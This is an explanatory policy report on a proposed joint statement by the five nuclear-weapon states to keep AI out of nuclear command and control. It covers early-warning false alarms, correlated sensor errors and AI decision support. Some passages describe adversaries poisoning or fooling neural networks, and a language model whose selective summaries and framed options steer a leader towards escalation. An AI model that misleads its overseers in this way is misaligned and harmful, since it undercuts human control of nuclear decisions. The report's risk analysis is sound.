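# Separating nuclear command and control from AI: accidental nuclear war and a joint statement by the five nuclear-weapon states

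## What nuclear command and control is, and what the proposal would change

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, people, procedures and networks that warn a government of nuclear attack, support its leader's decision and carry orders to its nuclear forces. One proposal for lowering the risk of accidental nuclear war is a joint statement in which China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States would commit to keeping artificial intelligence (AI) out of these systems. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises these five states as nuclear-weapon states, and diplomats call them the P5. The statement would be a political declaration, a public commitment without legal force.

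Governments have already made promises that sound similar to separation. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describe a 2022 commitment by Britain, France and the United States to responsible nuclear practices, and a meeting in November 2024 at which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping stressed human control over nuclear decisions. A promise of human control over the decision would still allow software to sort the satellite data, judge whether an attack was under way and rank the possible replies, as long as a president then gave the order in person. The American wording of 2022 goes further, because it requires a human in the loop for actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decision, but it allows AI to work alongside that human, whereas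 separation would remove the AI.

Full separation would go against what some of the people who shaped American policy want. Chris McGuire, a former State Department expert on nuclear arms control with Russia, argued in the ChinaTalk podcast *Nukes and AI* that people who shorten the policy to "no AI in NC3" get it "profoundly wrong". He expects AI to be used throughout the system, with large benefits for early warning and detection, and would reserve only the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University also stops short of full separation. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Jiang wants explicit red lines against AI that decides on nuclear use by itself or attacks nuclear command systems autonomously.

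The diplomatic setting is poor. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that year's NPT review conference ended without an agreed document. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) nonetheless suggests that there might be more room for agreement on issues involving both AI and nuclear weapons than on other issues in either field. This is the premise of a new research project at the institute rather than a finding.

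### From a missile warning to a launch order

The American system is the best documented of the five. According to *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, the system has more than 250 components, which successive governments added over several decades. The Pentagon lists five functions for it: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing the forces, and managing them (training, deployment and upkeep). Responding to a warning of attack involves most of these functions in a single sequence.

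If another country fired an intercontinental ballistic missile at the United States, infrared satellites would detect the heat of its engines within minutes of lift-off. After the engines burned out, early-warning radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom would take over the tracking.

The two streams of data feed into a warning and attack assessment system, which is meant to establish whether an attack on North America, or on American assets or allies, is really happening. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the assessment follows a rule the military calls "dual phenomenology", under which it draws on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar. The rule calls for different principles because a trick of the light that sets off an infrared sensor will not usually produce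 a radar track as well.

If the warning stands, the president immediately confers over emergency links with a small group of advisers, including the defense secretary and the most senior military officer. The advisers describe and assess the possible attack. The commander of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters responsible for nuclear operations, then explains the options for retaliation (Congressional Research Service, 2021). The president alone decides, and although the advisers may advise against an order, they must then transmit it and carry it out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024).

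The president authorises a launch through the "football", a communications device in a suitcase. Command posts turn the authorisation into a coded order, called an emergency action message, and send it to missile silos, bombers and submarines. One of these posts is STRATCOM's operations centre in Nebraska. Others are aircraft, so that the chain can survive the loss of the ground stations. One type of aircraft, the E-6B, also relays orders to submerged submarines. The launch crews check that the message is genuine, then act on it.

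All of this has to happen within the missile's flight time. Cortino and Murphy write that an intercontinental missile launched from the Soviet Union could reach the continental United States in less than thirty minutes. Detection and radar tracking take up the first part of that time, and sending the order and launching take up the last, which leaves only minutes for the conference and the decision. A submarine can fire from much nearer its target, which shortens the flight by an amount that depends on the submarine's position.

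The time pressure comes as much from a state's posture as from the speed of missiles. Under a posture called launch on warning, a state plans to retaliate after it detects an attack but before the warheads land, so it has to decide within the flight time. States usually want this option because missiles in fixed silos may not survive the strike. Submarines at sea probably would, so a British prime minister, who always has at least one missile submarine on patrol, has much less reason to act on a warning alone. The United States keeps the option of launching on warning, and outside analysts describe Russia's posture in similar terms. China's posture is disputed. American officials say it may be moving towards launch on warning, and Su and colleagues quote a retired senior colonel of its missile force who claimed in 2020 that China could retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed. Leaders who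 do not need to launch before the warheads land may have days or weeks to deliberate, as Lieutenant General John Shanahan points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025).

Engineers design these systems to meet two requirements, which the military calls "always/never". The forces must always be able to carry out a genuine order, under any conditions, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without the president's authority. These requirements can conflict. Speeding up the chain or adding routes for the order helps with "always", but each added route is another way for something to go wrong. Much of the argument over AI in NC3 repeats an older argument about this tradeoff.

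The system's boundary is harder to define than its core. Some of the warning radars also serve missile defence. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, by Shanahan's count, and many more networks and sensors outside NC3 feed into them or could. The Pentagon is also moving nuclear communications onto internet-like networks, as part of a modernisation that the Congressional Budget Office expects to cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034, including upkeep. Designers are therefore making software choices now that will be expensive to undo.

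The five states also don't mean the same thing by NC3. Su and colleagues report that in Chinese usage it refers mainly to the software and applications of technical command systems, while the American definition covers the whole infrastructure, from monitoring to force management. A joint promise to keep AI out of NC3 would bind the United States and China to different things unless it listed what the term covers.

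### Accidental use, unauthorised use and inadvertent escalation

Discussions of accidental nuclear war run together several dangers that have different causes, and separation would not help equally with all of them.

Accidental use is nuclear use that results from a technical fault or a false warning rather than from a decision based on facts. In 1983 Oko, a partly automated Soviet warning system, falsely reported an American missile attack. The Soviet Union did not respond. If it had launched nuclear weapons, the use would have been accidental even though a human gave the order, because the order would have been based on a false belief.

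Unauthorised use is use that a person or software orders or carries out without the authority to do so. In June 1950 General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force, reached a secret agreement with the officer in charge of the base that stored its atomic bombs. LeMay's command could take the bombs if an attack cut off communication with the president and the air force's alternate headquarters. A strike under that agreement would have happened without a presidential order. Use would also be unauthorised if an intruder forged a launch message or if software sent one without authority.

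Inadvertent escalation occurs when a deliberate act has an unforeseen effect on the other side that brings nuclear war closer. During the conflict of May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance at Pakistani targets. One strike hit an air base in Rawalpindi, close to Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said afterwards that the government had had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. If Pakistan had mistaken a missile for a nuclear one and responded with nuclear weapons, India's deliberate strike would have led to a nuclear escalation that neither country had planned.

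Keeping AI out of NC3 most directly addresses accidental use, where a faulty model might create or confirm a false warning, and unauthorised use, where an attacker might get into the system through the model. It does much less to address a case like Rawalpindi, where the AI was in a conventional missile and the danger came from how the other side interpreted the missile's approach.

### In, on and out of the loop

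Official statements use a few phrases to describe the human role. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person authorises the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts without authorisation and no person can stop it.

At a warning centre, for example, software might compare satellite and radar data and calculate that an attack is probable. If an officer must confirm the alert before it goes any further, the officer is in the loop. If the alert goes straight to the command posts and the officer has a few seconds to cancel it, the officer is on the loop. If the alert sets off a retaliatory launch and nobody can intervene, there is no human in the process. The second arrangement can in effect become the third, without any change to the design, if the system works faster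 than the officer can follow.

Even keeping a human in the loop may add little protection, because people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, a habit psychologists call automation bias. An officer who has seen the software be right a thousand times has good reason to trust it the next time. The phrase "human in the loop" specifies who must make the launch decision, but not how that person forms the beliefs behind it.

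The nuclear-armed states also lack a shared definition of human control, Su and colleagues find. One government may equate it with a human in the loop, another with a human on the loop. In UN talks on autonomous conventional weapons, Russia has called it inappropriate to discuss "forms and degrees of human involvement". American defence officials prefer to speak of human judgement over the use of force. Critics of "in the loop" object that it suggests a person steering a weapon from launch to impact, which is close to impossible in practice. The United States still uses the phrase for nuclear weapons.

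### Rules, classifiers and language models

"AI" covers kinds of software that fail in quite different ways, so the effect of a ban on AI in NC3 depends heavily on which kinds it covers.

The oldest kind is rule-based automation, in which programmers specify in advance what the machine should do with each input. It has been part of nuclear command since the 1950s, when the American SAGE system linked warning stations to air-defence centres through one of the first computer networks. Saltini's study for the European Leadership Network, *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2023), describes how both superpowers later automated parts of radar warning, missile guidance and the planning behind launch orders. Such systems work well when inputs are predictable but badly when something happens that the programmers did not foresee. Their great advantage is that an engineer can read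 the rule after a failure and find the mistake.

A trained classifier has no written rules of this sort. Engineers show it many labelled examples, such as sensor readings with and without a missile launch, and adjust it until it sorts them correctly. It can then label new readings. This can work far better than hand-written rules on noisy data. But the classifier is reliable only on data that resembles its examples, and with deep neural networks, which now dominate the field, nobody can easily trace why it chose a given label. Nuclear warning is a difficult case for this method because there are no real attacks to learn from. Developers have to use synthetic data based on guesses about what an attack would look like.

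Developers train language models on vast bodies of text to predict the next fragment of a sequence, and through this training the models become able to summarise reports, answer questions and propose courses of action. They typically fail by making fluent, confident statements that nothing in the evidence supports. While a misfiring classifier produces a wrong label, which a second sensor may contradict, a language model can produce a wrong account of the whole situation, with reasons that a tired reader may find persuasive. Shanahan adds AI agents, which pursue a task across networks with little supervision and are even harder to predict and confine.

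Saltini considers large language models and similar systems an exceptional risk to stability, and proposes a moratorium on high-risk models rather than a ban on all AI. Two years later, Shanahan still judged the most advanced models too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Judgments about model quality go out of date quickly, and these may already be too harsh. The shortage of data is harder to fix, because there have been few nuclear crises to draw data from, and better models don't change that.

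The risk depends on where software is used as well as what kind it is. An opaque model that routes messages through a damaged network can do limited harm, since the worst ordinary result is a delay. Using the same technique to judge whether an attack is under way has far more serious consequences. A rule that treats all software alike would ban the first use to prevent the second, and if it also covered rule-based automation, it would ban equipment that has been in service for decades.

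### What is publicly known about the five states

US official statements on this are general. General Anthony Cotton, as commander of STRATCOM, said the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop, but he did not specify which systems or functions. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who had written on the subject in 2024, told War on the Rocks (2026), an online defence magazine, that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon for now. The department is concentrating its AI work on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and has used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in its operations in Iran. They say work on the nuclear side continues, for example on the cybersecurity of NC3. This is the judgement of two informed outsiders, and the models and contracts behind it are not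 public.

Saltini writes that the nuclear-weapon states have already built AI into their NC3 systems, while Shanahan sees "no evidence" that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into NC3. Much of this disagreement arises because Saltini counts the rule-based automation of the Cold War as AI, while Shanahan has newer techniques in mind. That difference does not explain all of it. Cotton's statement, a version of which Shanahan quotes with approval, is hard to read as a plan to keep AI away from nuclear command, and AI-based cybersecurity tools inside NC3 count as AI inside NC3 on any literal reading.

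Saltini's 2023 survey is still the fullest comparison of the other four states, and it separates official sources from expert writing. The table shows its main results, with the official Russian position taken from Su and colleagues.

| State | Official | Reported or inferred by experts | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Command and decision-making are major areas for AI in national defence; strategic early warning needs improvement | Possible uses in threat detection, situation analysis and network defence; the technology is still immature for nuclear decisions | Whether AI handles warning data or serves nuclear command posts |
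| France | AI is useful for early warning, planning and resilient communications; humans will always have a role in nuclear decisions | Possible gains in threat detection and strike precision | Any use in the nuclear forces |
| Russia | No clear position on AI in nuclear systems | AI already in use for guarding sites and patrol routes and for decision support in daily operations; possible later use in semi-automatic transmission of launch orders | How far AI reaches into NC3 |
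| United Kingdom | AI is useful for data analysis, planning support and target detection; no explicit link to nuclear weapons | Possible uses in threat detection and in predicting an enemy's actions | Any use in the nuclear forces |

Most of these entries record interest in AI rather than fielded systems. The official British and French statements concern defence in general, so reading them as nuclear plans is an inference. Saltini also lists better attack assessment and "advanced decision support technology" as official American interests in AI, but those phrases come from a passage of the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that, as Cortino and Murphy quote it, does not mention AI. The only entries that describe present use concern Russia, and they come from experts.

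Evidence that China uses AI in nuclear command and control is largely inferred. China is building a layered warning network of satellites, over-the-horizon radars and radars designed to find stealth aircraft, and analysts believe that the data flow to joint command posts. Machine learning is an obvious candidate for such a network, but Su and colleagues say that nobody has yet tied AI directly to these efforts. Lora Saalman, who co-wrote that study, wrote in February 2026 that both China and the United States showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and nuclear-related systems, according to The Straits Times. These signs suggest deeper integration, but they are weaker evidence than an identified program.

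The growth of AI is better documented around the nuclear systems than inside them. Shanahan calls the spread of AI into nuclear-adjacent systems "all but certain", and the Pentagon's priorities as Scharre and Depp describe them fit that forecast. An intelligence analyst might use a language model to condense reports on an adversary's missile units. The summary could then go into a broader assessment that reaches the emergency conference, where nobody knows that a model helped produce it. No AI has entered NC3 at any point in this chain, so a declaration that covered only the warning sensors, the command posts and the links to the forces would not apply to the analyst's use of the model. This would be true even if each of those systems had an air gap, meaning no network connection to anything else.

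## False alarms and AI in early warning

The argument for separation is most concrete in early warning, where a machine's error can mislead a leader within minutes. None of the four best-known false alarms involved modern AI, but they show how warning systems fail and which checks kept the errors from spreading. Trained models could strengthen those checks or remove them.

### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

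On 9 November 1979 the screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attack, showed a full-scale Soviet strike. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that the display unmistakably showed an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. A test scenario had got into the live warning display, as Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter in a secret report that came with a White House memo, Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the alarm was false, so they began the procedures for a mass raid. The Pentagon's command centre convened a threat assessment conference, an emergency call one level below the conference that would bring in the president.

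Doubts arose within sixty seconds. Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, received some sensor data directly as well as through NORAD's computers. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. Brown wrote that the officers reached a firm conclusion in less than six minutes. Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, including three when test data was on the live system.

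By then ten fighters had taken off, as had the plane from which a president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, missile crews also went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. But Brown wrote that no American nuclear force had raised its alert. His account probably deserves more weight, because it comes from a secret report to the president written within two weeks of the event.

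Investigators never established exactly what had gone wrong. The U.S. Space Force describes a planned test of new software, with a simulated world war on an offline backup system. After four months of work, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarms of 1980. To check its lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. The chip began to replace some of the zeros with twos at random. *False Missile Alert* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1980), Brown's memo to Carter, lists three incidents. On 28 May the false numbers lasted six seconds and nobody acted on them. On 3 June SAC's screen showed 2 missiles and then 200, and in less than two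 minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Ten minutes later the Pentagon's screen began to show missiles too, and shortly afterwards it showed 220 that had supposedly already landed.

NORAD ruled out an attack because no satellite or radar had produced data that could explain the numbers. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, about as long as an intercontinental missile takes to arrive. Brown added that the duty officers had suspected a false alarm from the beginning.

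On 6 June NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to find the fault when the false numbers reappeared. Engineers had added a software check after 3 June to catch a repeat, but it did not immediately detect the new error. SAC's crews started their engines again, and SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes.

Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the false alerts for the Armed Services Committee. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), found that the officers had relied on three signs that there was no attack: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in an attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The senators concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. However, GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress, said that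 the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis".

Both judgements can be right. Nobody was close to ordering a launch, but the other side may see the precautions. On 3 June the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. Leonid Brezhnev had written privately to Carter after the 1979 alarm to complain of a "tremendous danger". Reporters later asked a Pentagon official whether Soviet officers might respond to American alert measures and set off a chain reaction. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the official would not rule it out and hoped that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

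The Archive's title comes from a story that Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, told about Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. In Gates's account, Brzezinski got a call at three in the morning saying that Soviet missiles were on their way, then a second call putting the number at 2,200. A minute before he meant to telephone the president, he got a third call saying that other warning systems had detected nothing. The Archive dates this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. The June alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, close to the time in the story, but Gates blamed an exercise tape, which matches the November alarm. His story is second-hand and may combine the two alarms.

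### The Soviet and Russian alarms of 1983 and 1995

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) stresses how tense the period was, with the United States preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe. The Oko satellites reported the launch of an American missile, then of four more. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields had lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight into the infrared sensor. This may have been the first such alignment since the system entered service the year before.

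Petrov reported a malfunction. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he did so mainly because he expected a real attack to be a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual. He was uncertain at the time, and Hackaday's *The False Alarm That Nearly Sparked Nuclear War* (2021) quotes him as saying that he realised after 23 minutes that nothing had happened. Engineers then rewrote the software to filter out reflections like those that had caused the alarm, according to the AI Incident Database.

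These details are less certain than the American ones. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, cautions that historians know these events mainly from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, because almost no documents are available. The 23-minute figure, for instance, comes from Petrov's own memory.

Petrov's judgement was good, but his main reason for doubting the alarm would have misled him in November 1979. He had learned to expect a massive attack, and the screens showed exactly that. His case is therefore weaker evidence than people often claim that human judgement is the best safeguard. On both occasions, the lack of detections by other sensors was evidence that the alarm was false.

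In January 1995 Russian radar detected a rocket that scientists had launched from Norway to study the northern lights. It looked like the first phase of an attack, and Boris Yeltsin said he had activated his nuclear command system, according to Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019). No declassified record establishes how long the alarm lasted or which check ended it. The radar had correctly detected a rocket, and a satellite that saw the launch would have confirmed it. NORAD faced a similar problem in March 1980, when a Soviet submarine crew fired four missiles in training and the projected path of one seemed to include part of North America. More sensors help in such cases only if they show where the rocket is going; otherwise officers need to know its purpose.

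### Why warning systems use two kinds of sensor

An infrared satellite has to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, but Hart and Goldwater note that other phenomena in the atmosphere and on the ground can produce signatures like those of a missile engine. Engineers cannot solve this by adjusting the sensor's sensitivity, because lowering it risks missing an attack and raising it overwhelms the operators with false detections.

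This is why the rule of dual phenomenology pairs the satellites with radars, which sunlight on a cloud does not affect. Radars can also give false alarms. In 1960 an American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack, but a satellite designed to detect engine heat would not have picked up those echoes. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) describes how Soviet designers also combined radars with satellites. Waiting for both delays confirmation of an attack, since radar detects a missile minutes after the satellite does.

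An early-warning system needs separate data routes as well as separate sensors. In June 1980 every sensor was working, but a device that packaged NORAD's results for transmission produced an error. The officers at SAC could recognise it because their command post also received data directly from the satellites and one of the radar systems. Before the alarms, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. Afterwards, according to a Joint Staff talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*, SAC had to wait for NORAD's statement of confidence or for supporting data direct from the sensors before alerting the bombers. The "human safeguards" that Brown praised therefore depended partly on direct connections to the sensors, which let officers check what NORAD sent.

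*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 essay in the Texas National Security Review, argues that an AI model that merged all the sensor data into one assessment would almost certainly have read the November 1979 incident as a real attack, because a realistic training tape supplies all the sensor data expected from an attack. This claim seems too strong for what happened that day. According to Brown, the false data reached NORAD's display while the satellites and radars themselves reported nothing, so a model connected to the raw feeds would have had the same contradictory evidence as the officers. A model that received only NORAD's processed data would not have had that evidence, so the essay's conclusion holds for that design. It also holds for any test that replaced every feed at once.

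### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation shows how much the independence of the sensors matters. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real system. Suppose that one in every 100,000 suspicious events is an attack, that each sensor detects 99% of attacks, and that each gives a false alarm in 0.1% of the other events. If p is the prior chance of an attack, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, Bayes' theorem gives the chance that an alarm is real:

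chance of attack = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

With these numbers, the probability that an alarm is real is about 1%. Even though the satellite correctly classifies 99.9% of harmless events, any given alarm is almost certainly false because harmless events are so much more common than attacks. Among 100 million events, 1,000 would be attacks. The satellite would detect 990 of them and raise about 100,000 false alarms.

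If the system also had a radar with the same error rates, and its errors were independent of the first sensor's, about 980 of the attacks and only about 100 harmless events would set off both sensors. An alarm from both would therefore be real about 91% of the time.

Now suppose the same AI model interprets the data from both sensors, which causes the radar to repeat half of the satellite's false alarms. About 50,000 harmless events now set off both sensors, and the chance that a double alarm is real falls to about 2%. The screen would still show two sensors in agreement, but the radar would add almost no evidence that the alarm was real.

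The table adds some variations on the same assumptions.

| What the sensors report | Real attacks per 100 million events | False alarms per 100 million events | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite alarm, radar not yet available | 990 | 100,000 | 1% |
| Satellite alarm, independent radar silent | 10 | 99,900 | 0.01% |
| Both alarm, errors independent | 980 | 100 | 91% |
| Both alarm, radar repeats 1% of the satellite's false alarms | 980 | 1,100 | 47% |
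| Both alarm, radar repeats half of them | 980 | 50,000 | 2% |
| Both alarm, radar repeats half, but the model has cut each sensor's false alarms tenfold | 980 | 5,000 | 16% |

If the radar repeats even one false alarm in a hundred, a double alarm is more likely to be false than real. The last row matters most for the argument over AI because it shows that a model could make each sensor ten times better, and pass any test of the sensors one at a time, while making their agreement far less reliable. With half of the false alarms in common, the model would have to cut each sensor's false-alarm rate 500-fold just to bring the chance that a double alarm is real back to 91%.

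A shared model could produce such an overlap if it learned from one set of simulated attacks and applied the same mistaken idea of an attack to both sensors. It might also use the satellite's alarm to interpret a faint radar echo, which is sensible if the alarm is right but otherwise leads the model to treat noise as confirmation. Shanahan warns more generally that errors from flawed models could spread across connected systems and give leaders false confidence. The size of the overlap in practice is unknown, and the figure of one half is only an assumption.

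The prior also changes with politics. If a crisis raised the chance that a suspicious event is an attack to one in 1,000, the same satellite alarm on its own would be real about half the time. The National Security Archive recounts the political scientist Scott Sagan's point that the 1979 and 1980 alarms came at fairly calm moments, and that officers might have reacted more strongly if the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious tension. Petrov had to judge his alarm at a tense moment.

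### Why trained classifiers are hard to validate

Engineers can measure one part of a classifier's performance, its false alarm rate, quite well because harmless events are plentiful. In the eighteen months to June 1980, the American command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings or changes to the sensors, and another 147 about possible threats. They moved up to a threat assessment conference four times and never convened a missile attack conference. Engineers can also label each event half an hour later, by whether warheads have landed. If a model handled 3,000 harmless events without a false alarm, a standard statistical rule would give 95% confidence that its false alarm rate was below 0.1%. To show a rate 500 times lower with the same confidence, engineers would need about 1.5 million harmless events without a false alarm.

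A model's ability to detect attacks is much harder to measure, given the lack of real ones. Satellites have recorded many launches in tests and exercises, so a model can learn what a particular missile's engine looks like. But a detection rate of 99% in simulations would mainly show how well the model recognised attacks its designers imagined, and an enemy would have good reason to choose a different one. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* makes the underlying point that people can recognise a bad output only if they have some ground truth to test it against.

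The rarity of attacks can also make a classifier's stated probabilities misleading. Engineers often train a classifier on roughly equal numbers of positive and negative examples, because otherwise the training set would contain too few of the rare kind. An alarm from the illustrative satellite would be right 99.9% of the time in a training set that was half attacks, but only 1% of the time in service. Engineers can correct for this if they know how rare attacks are, but they can only guess at that rate, and it changes during a crisis. An officer who reads "99.9% probability of attack" on a screen would need to know whether anyone had made the correction.

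Conditions also change after a model is trained. The alignment that caused Oko's false alarm may have been new to the system, and a classifier trained on its first year of data would have had no example of it. Hart and Goldwater mention that NORAD called routine conferences whenever it moved or reconfigured a sensor, because it expected unusual data afterwards. Each such change would also make a trained model's inputs differ from the data on which engineers had tested it. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, describe automation as often brittle for this reason, and add that an adversary can feed a neural network inputs that it will misread with high confidence, or tamper with its training data.

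Neural networks should not be held to a standard of transparency that older equipment never met. Hartinger's staff could not reproduce the November 1979 failure, which occurred in conventional software. Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests, although later analysis still blamed it. Engineers lacked a complete diagnosis in both cases, but they still moved software testing to a separate site, changed the line-check message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning, and added a display of what NORAD was sending to the other command posts. They could surround an AI model with similar checks, provided that the checks did not depend on the model.

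### How AI could reduce false alarms

Keeping AI out would leave in place a warning system with a record of errors. *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, GAO testimony from 1985, acknowledged that false events had continued after the repairs. Brown warned Carter that an unrelated fault might someday cause another false alert. People were part of the problem too. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote after the 1979 alarm that he was disturbed by "complacency" about false alerts. Brown worried that repeated false alarms would one day lead officers to ignore a real one. Better filtering would help, since operators who saw fewer false alarms would have more reason to take each alarm seriously.

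There is also a good technical case for using AI in early warning. GAO's auditors judged that NORAD could prevent failures like those of November 1979 and June 1980, but that mistaken readings of real objects could recur, because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions". Hand-written rules are weakest at handling exceptions, while trained models can generalise from examples to cases that no programmer listed, though not reliably. A model trained on thousands of research rockets, satellite launches, missile tests and pieces of falling debris might have identified the Norwegian rocket sooner than a radar crew could. War on the Rocks' *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, a 2024 article mostly about the dangers, accepts that AI is in principle well suited to analysing sensor data and identifying threats quickly.

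AI might also catch faults inside the warning system. In June 1980 the missile counts jumped about erratically and differed between command posts. Officers noticed this within minutes, and software could do so in less than a second. NORAD's repairs already used ordinary programs for part of this work, such as comparing each outgoing message with the data behind it, so much of the gain does not require AI. But the check that engineers wrote after 3 June did not immediately recognise the error of 6 June, though the same component had caused both. A model trained on normal traffic might have flagged the second error without anyone having described it in advance.

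The largest possible gain from AI in early warning is time. If a president has only minutes to decide, every minute that officers spend on contradictory screens leaves less time to deliberate. The alarm of 3 June took half an hour to close formally. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, despite its doubts, accepts that AI could help resolve conflicting signals faster. Horowitz and colleagues also expect that automation, used properly, could make nuclear operations more reliable, reduce accidents and give leaders more time in a crisis. They point to nuclear power plants and commercial airliners, where automation has improved safety. This comparison is limited because airlines and power plants operate every day and learn from many real cases, whereas early-warning systems have never faced a real nuclear attack.

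### What each side needs to be true

For AI to make warning safer, its errors on one sensor would have to be almost unrelated to its errors on the other. In the illustrative case, an overlap of one false alarm in a thousand lowers the probability that a double alarm is real only from 91% to about 83%, but an overlap of one in a hundred halves it. Designers might get close to this independence by having separate teams train separate models on separate data, and by giving officers a direct line from each sensor that bypasses the models. The officers would have to keep using that line, although people tend to stop checking a machine that is usually right. The leader would also have to be given the time saved. A government that learned to confirm an attack in two minutes might instead plan to launch sooner. Horowitz and colleagues expect the states that most fear losing their ability to retaliate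 to be the most willing to accept risky automation, and those states also have the strongest reasons to plan for an earlier launch.

Separation is the safer choice only if three conditions hold. First, shared models or training data must create an overlap in errors that tests can't find in advance. This is plausible, because the double false alarms that matter are too rare to show up in a few years of trials. Second, conventional software must deliver most of the available benefit. The repairs of 1980 suggest that it can for faults in computers and communications, but the 1995 alarm suggests that it may not for real objects that look like missiles. Third, the false alarms that AI could have prevented must be less dangerous than the ones it would add. Past alarms can't settle this, because officers caught them all and none involved a trained model.

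The War on the Rocks article proposes a common test for such claims. Governments would set a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch and judge the whole system against it, whatever mixture of AI and older technology it contained. The test is modelled on civil nuclear safety, where American regulators decided by 1986 that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. Analysts map the chains of failures that could lead to an accident and estimate the probability of each. The method would hold both designs to the same standard, which neither side of the debate now does. But the result would depend heavily on how often two sensors are wrong at the same time, and nobody has a good estimate of that for sensors that share an AI model.

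## AI advice to leaders in a nuclear crisis

An early-warning system only detects whether missiles are on their way. In a crisis, a leader also has to judge what the other side intends, whether its preparations are defensive, and which response might stop it without provoking it. Militaries increasingly use AI to help with such judgments. This software, known as decision support, sorts information, assesses a situation or proposes options, and leaves the decision to a person. Pledges of human control over nuclear use allow it, so a leader could formally make the decision while software determined most of the information and advice behind it.

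### How a leader can keep the decision and lose control of it

Suppose two nuclear-armed states are a week into a confrontation, and one moves its mobile missile launchers out of their bases. The other state's intelligence agencies collect several thousand reports that day, and a language model condenses them into two pages for the president's advisers. The model omits a report that the same units left their bases for an exercise in the same week of the previous year. The president can ask any question, but has no reason to ask about a report that nobody in the room has seen.

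The model also drafts the options. If it lists only a show of force, a conventional strike and a nuclear threat, a president who picks the mildest has still escalated. A president may well also react differently to "wait for confirmation" than to "accept the risk of losing the missile force", though both can describe the same choice.

Speed makes both problems harder to notice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that in the war against Iran the US military reportedly used its Maven Smart System to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it once took. A government could use the saved time to deliberate, but commanders used to answers within minutes may come to see an adviser who wants an hour to check the sources as an obstacle. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military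 and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, warn that people who rely on a language model's advice may carry out its proposals "with minimal deliberation", which would in effect leave the decisions to the model.

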